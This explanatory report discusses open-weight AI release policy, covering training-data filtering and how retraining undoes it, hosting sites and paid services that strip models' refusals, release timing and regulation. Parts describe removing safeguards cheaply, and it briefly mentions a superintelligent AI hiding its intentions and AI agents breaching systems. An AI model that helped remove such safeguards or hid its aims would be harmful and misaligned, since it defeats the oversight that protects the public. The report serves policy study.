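O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models further on the subject that had been filtered out, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read). The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this further training as models with the best defences added after the original training. Fine-tuning on harmless data quickly undid one of those other defences but did not restore the filtered knowledge, so filtering also protects against users who weaken a model by accident.

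The protection failed when the researchers supplied the missing information with the question. They wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models each one with a scientific abstract containing the answer, and filtered and unfiltered models both did well. Adding a second defence, which disrupts how a model processes hazardous text, helped at first, but no combination of defences held when the researchers both supplied the abstracts and retrained the model.

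It is unclear how much this failure matters. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a model can find the information by searching, so can its user, and the model adds little. But a novice who finds a paper may not understand it, so a model that explains it may still provide uplift. Casper and colleagues add that human experts search more effectively than novices. A model ignorant of biology might also search poorly, but they knew of no direct test of this in large models.

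The results may also not hold for leading models. The filtered models were weak for their size, and the questions tested knowledge rather than the ability to carry out a plan. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with o4-mini suggested that its filtering had given little protection. Developers seldom publish how much data they removed or how, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filtered badly or the method works less well in larger models.

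O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to comply, which a model can show without special knowledge.

### What it costs to put the knowledge back

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that a training run of 305 million tokens costs about $50 in rented computing. They treat that run as enough to restore the lost knowledge, whereas O'Brien and colleagues say the models withstood it. The difference hardly matters to a determined actor, since ten times as much training would still cost only about $500.

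Suitable data may be a larger obstacle than computing. O'Brien and colleagues note that the dataset and tests they relied on cost more than $200,000 to make, and that genuinely dangerous material would require rarer expertise. The researcher Zhang imagines, who has less than $1,000, could pay for the computing but not for a dataset like that. A well-funded group could pay for both and share the result.

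When the data is already public, filtering gives much less protection. Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, studied models that predict the properties of proteins instead of writing text. They trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters without proteins from viruses. This filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but left them about as good at other proteins. As models grew, the filtered ones gained only 36% of the usual improvement at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, compared with 99% for other proteins. Restoring the lost performance cost less than $80 even for the largest model, because the missing sequences were easy to obtain.

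Two other studies from 2026 tried to make filtering more precise or more durable, using medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) removed individual words and phrases from the training data. For the same loss of medical ability, this did less damage to the related subject of biology than removing whole documents did. In the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, it reduced medical ability as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 7,000, compared with a factor of about 30 for removing whole documents.

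Someone who retrains the model can concentrate on medicine, so the factor of 7,000 doesn't measure how much retraining it takes to undo the filter. The most thorough version of word-level filtering withstood 13 times as much retraining as an unlearning method, while document filtering withstood only 1.5 times as much. The figure for document filtering is far below the tenfold advantage O'Brien and colleagues found. The two teams compared filtering against different defences and measured recovery differently, so the size of the advantage is still uncertain.

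*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) added active suppression to filtering: at regular intervals during training, the model was trained to become worse at predicting medical text. For a model with about 1 billion parameters, undoing the protection then took about 20 times as much medical text as with filtering alone. That was still only about 2.1 million tokens, or roughly 0.01% of the number used in the model's original training. The protection counted as undone once the model could predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered one, an ability that may recover faster than the ability to answer questions.

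Both text studies found that their methods had a stronger effect in larger models, as did Maiwald and colleagues for proteins. This is encouraging, because the most dangerous models are large. But Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the largest model in any of these studies. If cost rose in proportion to size, the $50 run would cost about $20,000 for Kimi K3. The cost could be higher if larger models need more data, or lower if the model uses only some of its parameters at a time. Even so, $20,000 is too much for most lone attackers but well within reach of an organised group.

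### Does filtering suit cybersecurity?

Most users lose little when a developer filters biology out of the training data, since few people need a chatbot that knows about dangerous viruses. Cybersecurity is harder to filter because attackers and defenders need many of the same skills. Casper and colleagues list it as an open question whether filtering can separate offensive skills from defensive ones.

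An attacker and a person investigating an attack can submit the same malicious code, so a filter that checks only the code can't distinguish between them, which *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) describes as an asymmetry problem. This was why Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 during the July 2026 attack on its systems, after commercial models had refused to analyse the evidence.

A developer who filters knowledge out of an open model's training data removes it for everyone, whereas a company can lift a closed model's refusals for customers it trusts. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that defenders will need AI with offensive skill. If so, filtering might weaken defenders more than determined attackers, who could use another model.

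Even strict filtering of the training data might leave much of the danger. Extra training on hacking puzzles barely improved gpt-oss, whose failures came mostly from general weaknesses. If hacking depends mainly on programming and persistence, removing texts about hacking won't remove the ability, and no developer will remove programming from a general model.

A narrower filter might work better. *CyberDualEval* (2026) divides each of 430 security tasks into explaining a flaw, demonstrating that it exists and turning it into a working attack. A developer could try to remove only the training material on working attacks. But *CyberDualEval* notes that public code collections use the terms for a demonstration and an attack inconsistently, so labels alone would be a poor guide to what to remove.

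*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes a method in which developers mark practical offensive text during training instead of deleting it, and leave conceptual and defensive text unmarked. The terms used to recognise offensive text include Metasploit and nmap, tools that professional testers also use. Because the knowledge stays in the model, marking is closer to a safeguard that someone might remove than to leaving the knowledge out.

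Moonshot chose to reduce the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which suggests that at least one developer thinks the separation is possible. But only a worst-case test, not a lower score at release, could measure how cheaply someone could train the ability back in.

### Deciding when to publish

If a developer can't make the worst variant safe enough, it can delay the release or cancel it. The most direct rule is to set a limit on dangerous capability, run a worst-case test and publish only if the result is below the limit. OpenAI came close to this with gpt-oss, whose release it delayed for further safety work. But a developer that chooses the limit itself and keeps it secret can change it after seeing the result.

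Such a rule can allow options between full release and none. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes tiers of openness in which access depends on demonstrated safety. Most models would stay open. For a model that crosses a danger threshold but is valuable to science, the developer would let only approved researchers download the weights, much as the UK Biobank shares medical data. Other researchers could use the model in a controlled environment without receiving the weights.

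A failure could be worse in the tier that lets researchers download the weights, because one careless or dishonest researcher could leak them to everybody. The controlled environment keeps the weights with the host. Özcan and colleagues also accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier.

Developers can also open access gradually. OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2 in 2019, 264 days after announcing it, while Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights after 11 days. In the meantime, the developer can watch how people use the hosted model and change its release plans. Casper and colleagues discuss technical compromises, such as giving users part of a model and keeping the rest on the developer's servers. They warn that this approach is slow and that attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part.

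Delaying a release improves safety only if defenders use the time to fix their systems before attackers get an equally good model elsewhere.

### Who does withholding delay?

Daniel Commey turns this question into a mathematical model in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*. A developer has a model that could help both attackers and defenders, and chooses one of four policies:

- controlled access, with the weights kept private
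- early access for selected defenders, followed by public release
- immediate release with default safeguards
- immediate release with minimal restrictions

Commey distinguishes sophisticated adversaries, who correspond to determined actors, from opportunistic ones. If the developer withholds the weights, sophisticated adversaries can look for a substitute, for instance by stealing a model or waiting for a rival's release. They can also remove any safeguards. Opportunistic adversaries mostly use what is easy to get, so safeguards deter some of them. Defenders can look for substitutes too, but they may be slower because they have less money or have to obey the law.

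If a group finds substitutes at an average rate of λ per year, its chance of having one after t years is 1 − e^(−λt). Commey also calculates each group's total time with access, discounting later years at a rate of ρ. The total is λ / (ρ(λ + ρ)), which rises with λ, so withholding gives sophisticated adversaries an advantage in access exactly when they find substitutes faster than defenders do.

Commey's main example uses rates of 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, with ρ = 0.35.

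| | Sophisticated adversaries | Defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait for a substitute | 1.05 years | 1.43 years |
| Chance of having one within a year | 61% | 50% |
| Discounted years of access if the developer withholds | 2.09 | 1.90 |
| Discounted years of access after immediate release | 2.86 | 2.86 |
| Gain from immediate release | 0.77 | 0.95 |

Withholding delays both defenders and adversaries, but it delays defenders more, which leaves adversaries ahead by an average of 0.18 discounted years. Defenders would still find a substitute first about 42% of the time.

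The result doesn't mean the developer should publish, because an opportunistic adversary with no prospect of finding a substitute would gain the whole 2.86 discounted years from a release. Commey therefore adds the harm such people do, the benefits of wider access and the disadvantage of being unable to reverse a release. With the main example's values, the best policy is to give selected defenders the model 1.72 years early. Immediate release with safeguards is a close second, followed by controlled access, and release with minimal restrictions is clearly worst. Minimal restrictions do so badly mainly because Commey assumes default safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse. Removable refusals can therefore be worth having even though they leave the worst variant unchanged.

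A head start for defenders also has to be long enough. If selected defenders need about five months on average to put protections in place, a six-month head start gives them a 60% chance of finishing before the model is released publicly and before adversaries first get a substitute. A two-week head start gives them only a 9% chance. At these rates, Z.ai's two-week delay in releasing GLM-5.3 would have achieved little, though a partner with one urgent flaw to fix could work much faster.

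Commey chose the rates and other values for illustration, and nobody has measured them. The best policy depends heavily on these values. Controlled access was best in 18.3% of 2,048 combinations, but this share rose to 32.3% when Commey allowed a wider range of values. A developer can use the calculation to identify which quantities to try to estimate, but not to determine which policy is right.

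The calculation also leaves out some things that matter for open weights, including partly useful substitutes, adversaries learning from one another, and events that give both groups a substitute at the same moment, such as a rival's open release. If such a release came once a year on average, in addition to the other sources, the rates would rise to 1.95 and 1.70, and the adversaries' advantage would shrink from 0.18 discounted years to 0.05. In a market with frequent open releases, withholding one model would do little to favour attackers over defenders, but it would also delay both groups much less.

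### The case for accepting some misuse

A developer that withholds a model gives up the benefits of open release. With open weights, organisations can keep sensitive data on their own machines, adapt a model to local needs and continue using it if a supplier changes its terms. Özcan and colleagues report that GitHub hosted nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, almost twice as many as the year before. They also cite an estimate that open-source software adds about 2.2% to national economies in the long run, but acknowledge that studies of open AI models are scarce. Open weights also make safety research easier. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered models so that others could study how a model that lacks knowledge differs from one whose knowledge is suppressed.

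In 2025, some of the people most worried about AI escaping human control considered the release of open models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. They guessed that it would cause about 100,000 deaths a year on average, mostly through a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19. They still thought it would probably do more good than harm, because researchers outside the large companies could study the models and the public would see how capable AI had become. Both effects might reduce the risk of a much larger catastrophe.

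The argument depends on how large that catastrophe is. Its proponents put expected deaths from AI takeover and similar causes at about a fifth of humanity, or 1.6 billion people. On those figures, a year of open release would prevent as many deaths as it caused if it reduced the expected toll by one part in 16,000. Nobody can measure an effect that small, or even be sure of its direction. Open models also help people outside the large companies make AI more capable, which could increase the risk of takeover. Anyone who thinks a takeover is very unlikely has much less reason to accept the deaths from open release.

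The benefit to research may also not require the most capable models. Critics of the argument observed that outside safety researchers had made little use of DeepSeek's largest models and worked mainly with small ones. If so, developers could withhold their largest models and lose little of this benefit. Closed developers could further reduce research's need for open weights by giving researchers deeper access to their own models.

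Even the proponents' argument supports filtering training data and limiting capabilities. They would not campaign for such releases, and they wanted companies that publish these models to at least remove virology from the training data. They expected open release to become harmful once models could greatly speed up AI research or survive and copy themselves without human help.

### When others fill the gap

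Suppose the highest score on dangerous biology among public models with safeguards removed is 70, and a developer has a new model that would score 78. The developer can keep the maximum at 70 either by withholding the model or by filtering its training data so that its worst variant scores 50. Filtering still lets people use the model for everything else. If a rival publishes an unfiltered model that scores 78, the maximum rises to 78 in either case.

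How long withholding a model helps therefore depends on how close the next developer is. When Amazon's Ergo came out, it was 84 days further behind the best closed models than Kimi K3.1 Pro was, by Raschka's figures. If Moonshot had withheld Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model would have been at most 84 days further behind in general ability, and perhaps less if another open model was ahead of Ergo. The gap could be much wider in a single subject, such as biology, if only one developer were strong in it.

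Rival developers also disagree about what is safe. Özcan and colleagues contrast Anthropic, which flagged Claude Opus 4 as potentially able to help with weapons of mass destruction, with DeepSeek, which published an updated R1 that scored higher than Opus 4 on a set of general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure help with weapons, so the two models may not have been equally dangerous. But nothing obliged DeepSeek to check whether they were, or to follow Anthropic's judgement.

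Developers are more likely to adopt a precaution that their rivals have taken if they give up little by doing so. Withholding a model can mean losing customers and influence, while the training-data filter in *Deep Ignorance* added little to the cost of training and did no measurable harm to general ability. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtering code, so other developers can copy it. They also noted that several leading companies had already mentioned filtering their own training data.

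## What still helps after the weights are public?

If a rival publishes a model that scores 78 without safeguards, the maximum never falls below 78 again, because nobody can recall the copies. Others can still make the best variant harder to get, limit the damage someone can do with it, or delay the next release that raises the maximum. Most of these measures hinder opportunistic actors more than determined ones. The main exceptions are measures that deny attackers something else they need besides a model, such as custom-made DNA or a target with unfixed flaws.

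### What hosting sites take down

Hugging Face can remove a model or suspend the account that uploaded it. The company bans sexual material involving minors and anything unlawful, according to *Hugging Face Content Policy* by ConductAtlas, which archives and annotates the site's rules. ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy* also lists non-consensual sexual content. One clause, which ConductAtlas labels as applying to Australian users, requires people to minimise the risk that an upload could generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. Another clause lets Hugging Face restrict content outside its listed categories as machine learning develops, but ConductAtlas notes that it gives no criteria or procedure for doing so.

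A model is harder to judge than a picture because a moderator can see what a picture shows, while the same language model, stripped of its safeguards, can help both a security tester and a thief. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* says that models need more in-depth analysis than static content. Users can report a model, but Hugging Face's *Moderation* page explains that a report opens a public discussion, which might draw more attention to the model.

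Hugging Face's enforcement has been patchy. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported in November that the company had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks but left many others up. In July the site hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "abliterated", meaning that someone had removed their ability to refuse. One removal doesn't show what rule the moderators follow, but if they look mainly at how uploaders advertise a model, an uploader can avoid removal by writing a blander description.

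A clear ban doesn't guarantee enforcement either. *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* (Moon, 2026) describes an investigation in which most of the models would generate non-consensual deepfakes despite a ban on them.

The case for takedowns is that even a little inconvenience stops many people. Bengio and colleagues take this view of casual wrongdoers, but there is little direct evidence about AI models. The closest comparison is copyright, where research cited in *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) found that demoting piracy sites in search results was effective. The popularity of the family in Ollama's library suggests that convenience also matters for stripped models. Removing that family from the library would probably affect more opportunistic users than deleting a thousand obscure uploads.

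Determined users respond to takedowns by making copies. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced a ban on models of real people under pressure from payment processors. It gave uploaders a short period before it removed the models. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, users organised on Discord to archive the models and then uploaded them to Hugging Face. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a similar move after Reddit banned its main deepfake forum. Many members went to MrDeepFakes, a dedicated site where they could also get technical help.

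Partial removal does little to stop determined users because they need only one surviving copy. Suppose moderators catch each of ten copies of a model with a probability of 90%, independently of the others. A casual user who tries one link will fail 90% of the time. Someone who tries all ten will succeed if at least one copy survives, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Copies on other sites raise that probability further.

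Takedowns might work better against the largest models. A copy of Kimi K3 with its safeguards removed would be about 1.4 terabytes even when compressed, so few hobbyists would keep one. A site might be able to delete it before many people had finished downloading it, but moderators would have to notice it within hours, and thousands of models openly labelled as having no safeguards have stayed on Hugging Face for months.

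### Companies that run stripped models for others

Most people who want to use a very large model have to rent access to it, which gives the host a chance to intervene. Adam Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism, calls size a logistics barrier and not a safety property. In *Guardrails Under Test*, Hadley (2026) warns that size stops being a barrier once someone with enough hardware offers a model without safeguards as a service. Researchers have already removed refusals from the trillion-parameter Kimi K2, although Hadley notes that this often damages models of that size.

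Abliteration AI, a start-up, already sells access to open-weight models without safeguards for $20 a month, according to Mills's *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month* (2026). Mills reports that testers used the service to remove safeguards from major models in under ten minutes and then obtained instructions for dangerous activities. heise online's *Abliteration AI verdient Geld mit enthemmten KI-Modellen* (2026) describes the service as useful to security teams but also a new source of misuse.

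A hosted service makes the stripped model easier to use, but it also restores some of the control a developer loses by publishing weights. The host receives every request, takes payment and can close accounts. It could let a verified security firm test its own network while blocking questions about pathogens. In the earlier formula, this would raise s for biology and leave it low for hacking.

Hadley argues that inference providers, the companies that run models for others, should investigate customers who run stripped models at scale. A provider that sells unrestricted answers has little reason to do this voluntarily. Laws could require it, and Civitai's experience suggests that payment companies could also apply pressure.

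Such duties would mainly affect people who have money but little engineering skill. If every host checked its customers, someone like the researcher in Zhang's example would have to rent a server, load the model and keep it running. A group with a competent engineer could still do this, because a company that rents out bare machines doesn't normally see what its customers ask a model. The company could at least check the identity of anyone who rents enough memory to run a frontier model.

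Providers can also move abroad. Hadley imagines a frontier model with its safeguards removed, running in a permissive jurisdiction and open to anyone with an account. National rules would then matter only if payment companies or network operators refused to deal with the service. None of these duties affect a model small enough to run on a home computer.

### Repairing software before attackers catch up

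The capability lag gives defenders several months when the best closed models are stronger than any model attackers can strip of its safeguards. Defenders can use the closed models to find flaws and write fixes before an open model can find the same flaws. Defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview, but that count does not show how many were fixed.

Known flaws accumulate when defenders find them faster than they repair them. Suppose defenders start using a closed model to find 1,000 flaws a month and repair 600. If an equally capable open model is released six months later, 2,400 known flaws will remain, and the open model will probably find many of them. A better closed model makes this backlog grow faster unless it also speeds up repair. Programmers still have to check that a fix works and doesn't break anything else, and customers still have to install it.

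In the Firefox experiment, GLM-5.3 built some of its attacks in as little as 12 hours, so a software maker that publishes a fix on Monday may have only until Tuesday to get it onto users' machines. Even when the maker finds and repairs a flaw successfully, the fix can reach users too late, and publishing it can temporarily increase the danger for anyone who hasn't installed it.

Software makers could respond by publishing a fix only when the update is ready to install. This is harder for projects that develop their code in public, and it does nothing for devices that nobody updates, such as the home router in the earlier example.

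Defenders may also need open models, as Hugging Face did when it turned to GLM-5.2 during the July attack. A rule that kept such a model from everyone would have left the company without it.

### Screening DNA orders and watching for misuse

In biology, defenders can control physical materials. Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence usually has to order DNA from a company. The company can compare the order with sequences from dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. These checks work equally well whether the customer got the sequence from a textbook, a closed model or a model with its safeguards removed.

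Screening is a weakest-link problem, like the city wall in Varian's example. If nineteen of twenty suppliers screen carefully, a determined buyer can go to the twentieth. Buyers can also split an order among several suppliers so that none sees the whole sequence, unless the suppliers share information. Screening also can't stop someone who grows a bacterium found in nature, such as the one that causes anthrax.

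Özcan and colleagues recommend that national security, cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies set up teams to monitor and respond to AI incidents. The teams would track signs of misuse (such as AI-generated attack code), exchange intelligence with other countries, and run exercises that simulate attacks using open-weight models. Because there is no central record of how open-weight models are used, investigators would have to examine seized computers and damaged systems to learn which model an attacker had used.

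### What governments regulate

The American government considered restricting open models in the summer of 2026. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) discussed a ban on Chinese models that the administration was reportedly considering. By September, Washington had debated a ban and decided against it, according to *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) by Mozilla, which campaigns for open technology.

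Chatham House argued that an American ban on Chinese models would hurt American start-ups more than it would improve safety. It advised Britain not to copy any such restrictions, citing an estimate from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that about 80% of start-ups using open models depend on Chinese ones. A ban also wouldn't lower the maximum misuse risk, because criminals could keep their copies and people abroad could go on sharing them, while law-abiding American defenders would lose access.

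An executive order of 2 June 2026 addresses capability more directly. According to Hadley, it directs agencies to set up a voluntary review of models before release and a classified test of their cyber abilities. The test is meant to determine which models count as "covered frontier models". If developers cooperate, a review could delay a release that would raise the maximum available hacking capability, but a developer that wants to publish anyway can ignore the review.

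A bill under discussion in August would go further by requiring licences. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI #179 Part 2* that full licensing would apply only to companies with very large revenues and AI spending, and that the bill wouldn't require them to reduce catastrophic risk below any set level. According to an early reading produced with an AI model, the bill would not end open releases, but the regulator could change the thresholds.

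The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models. Providers of open models are exempt from some of the paperwork unless the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10^25 calculations. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

The Act does much less about people who modify models. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. Hadley cites a case in which less than $200 of training reduced a 70-billion-parameter model's refusals to about 1%. If the original training cost $300 million, a third would be around $100 million, and almost nobody who removes a model's safeguards will spend close to that. A lower threshold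 would cover more of these people, but it would also cover huge numbers of harmless fine-tunes and be hard to enforce against anonymous uploaders.

| Rule or proposal | Whom it covers | Effect on the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| American pre-release review | Developers who volunteer | Could delay a rise in hacking ability |
| American ban on Chinese models, debated and declined | Users in the United States | None |
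| American licensing bill | Companies with very large revenue and AI spending | Could delay a rise if the regulator refuses a licence |
| European duties for systemic risk | Developers who offer the largest models in Europe | Could delay or reduce the next rise |
| European rule on modified models | People who retrain a model on a very large scale | Almost none |

China promotes open weights as an alternative to closed American models. In July 2026, Xi Jinping presented a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization as a route to international cooperation. Chatham House criticises the Chinese and American governments for concentrating on who may have which models instead of what the models can do. As long as leading open models come from China, American and European rules can delay the arrival of a more capable safeguard-free variant only if Chinese developers follow them or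 China adopts similar rules.

### Scott Alexander's case for waiting

Since few of these rules restrict what developers publish, governments are in effect waiting for clearer evidence of harm. The writer Scott Alexander defends waiting in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, although he thinks open-weight AI probably can't last. He argues that the public hates preparing for disasters but readily reacts, or overreacts, after the first one happens. Because people who worry about AI have limited political influence, he thinks they should use it only on dangers for which the first warning would come too late.

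Alexander puts a takeover by a superintelligent AI in that category, because such an AI would hide its intentions until it was ready. He excludes criminal hacking because hackers would cause some billions of dollars in damage, and governments would panic and ban open weights long before the internet collapsed.

Alexander extends the argument to biological terrorism. Most such attackers are incompetent, and the median death toll in the attacks he looked up is zero. He reasons that AI will make them twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective. That might mean two deaths from anthrax letters instead of one, and governments would then act. He also thinks the defenders of open weights deserve a chance to prove him wrong, because open models protect people from depending on a few companies.

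He accepts policies that are worthwhile for other reasons, even if they incidentally make open releases harder. This standard would allow DNA screening, faster software updates and probably some checks on hosts.

### The Belfer Center's pre-mortem

In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has gone wrong and work out what caused it. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026), published at Harvard's Belfer Center on 15 October, examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. It also makes nine predictions that events could prove wrong.

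Stephen Casper told the *Harvard Gazette* that he expects the first major attack to involve either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one (Pazzanese, 2026, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*). This prediction is fairly hard to prove wrong, because even if the attackers used a well-safeguarded closed model, many people would conclude from their success that the safeguards must have been poor. It also covers both kinds of model without indicating which is likelier to be used, so it can't settle whether open models deserve stricter treatment.

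The pre-mortem is more useful as an argument about timing. Casper says the choices companies and governments make now will largely determine what happens, and he hopes the work will help prevent an attack or at least inform the response to one.

The disagreement with Alexander is partly about what counts as a warning. The pre-mortem defines a major event as terrorism that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Alexander gives hacking that causes billions of dollars in damage as an example of a tolerable first shock. If terrorists did the hacking, it would meet the pre-mortem's definition of a major event.

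### Do small harms come first?

So far they have. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports that a group aligned with al-Qaeda used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before a deadly explosion in New Delhi in November 2025. Former members of Boko Haram told Antonia Juelich, a co-author of the pre-mortem, that the group had begun using AI years earlier. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) describes the group's use of AI in combat and daily operations. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* also expects AI's effect on terrorism to be cumulative, not revolutionary.

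It is less clear that small harms lead to action. By July, Tech Against Terrorism had linked AI-assisted plots to more than 70 deaths, but the American government still declined to ban open models. In November, the US Government Accountability Office found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when investigators asked. All four are closed, so the findings are a reason to improve their safeguards, but not obviously a reason to restrict open weights.

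Accidents have had more effect. Pazzanese reports that AI agents from several American companies breached hundreds of corporate and government systems in 2026, and that OpenAI then said it would pause training its most advanced models. That supports Alexander's claim that people react to shocks, although the pause was one company's decision and didn't apply to open models.

A biological attack might provoke a much stronger response. The 2001 anthrax letters killed five people and, according to an article from the Combating Terrorism Center, greatly influenced President Bush and his war cabinet. But a strong response can be directed at the wrong target. Immediately after the 11 September attacks, senior officials were pushing to attack countries such as Iraq. Breaking Defense (2026) similarly warns that a major AI-enabled attack could lead to unpredictable, heavy-handed rules, including limits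 on distributing models.

Alexander acknowledges that a biological warning might never come. Biological attacks are rare and AI improves quickly, so there may be no attempt between when AI helps a little and when it helps enormously. Suppose attempts occur at random times, at an average rate of *a* per year, and the interval lasts *T* years. The chance of no attempt during the interval is e^(−*aT*). At one attempt per year, that is 37% for a one-year interval and 61% for a six-month interval.

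He replies that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly. At three attempts a year, the chance of a year with no attempts falls to 5%. But an attempt works as a warning only if people learn that AI helped. If investigators discovered this in one in three cases, the chance of a year with no recognised warning would return to 37%. This is a particular problem for open models, because someone who runs one at home leaves no record with the developer. He also replies that hacking will alarm people first. This is more convincing because hacking is common, but rules written in response to hacking might not cover biology.

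A closed model's developer can withdraw it after the first attack, but a ban on open releases can only stop more capable models from being released. Suppose the best open model scores 50, just enough for a modest attack, somebody takes nine months to carry one out, and the best open models gain two points a month. By the day of the attack, a model scoring 68 is already public. If governments need another six months to agree on a ban, the best open model will score 80 by the time the ban begins. The ban might prevent something worse, but attackers would keep the models already released.

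Waiting is therefore safest where damage is limited and repairable, as with most hacking, and riskiest where one attack could kill very large numbers of people. Software makers still need to prepare for hacking in advance, since they can't fix years of neglected flaws in a week.

Governments can also study a disaster before it happens. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) warns against inferring future risks only from past experience, and proposes systematically generating detailed scenarios and combining them with numerical estimates. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) points out that the US government has required insurers for years to put a price on hypothetical terrorist attacks, and argues that it should do the same for the most severe AI risks.

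The resulting prices would be rough, because nobody has data on such attacks. But the exercise would not restrict anyone's models, so it would use little of the political influence that Alexander wants to save. Governments could also use it to agree in advance on how to respond to a first attack, which could shorten the six-month delay in the example above.
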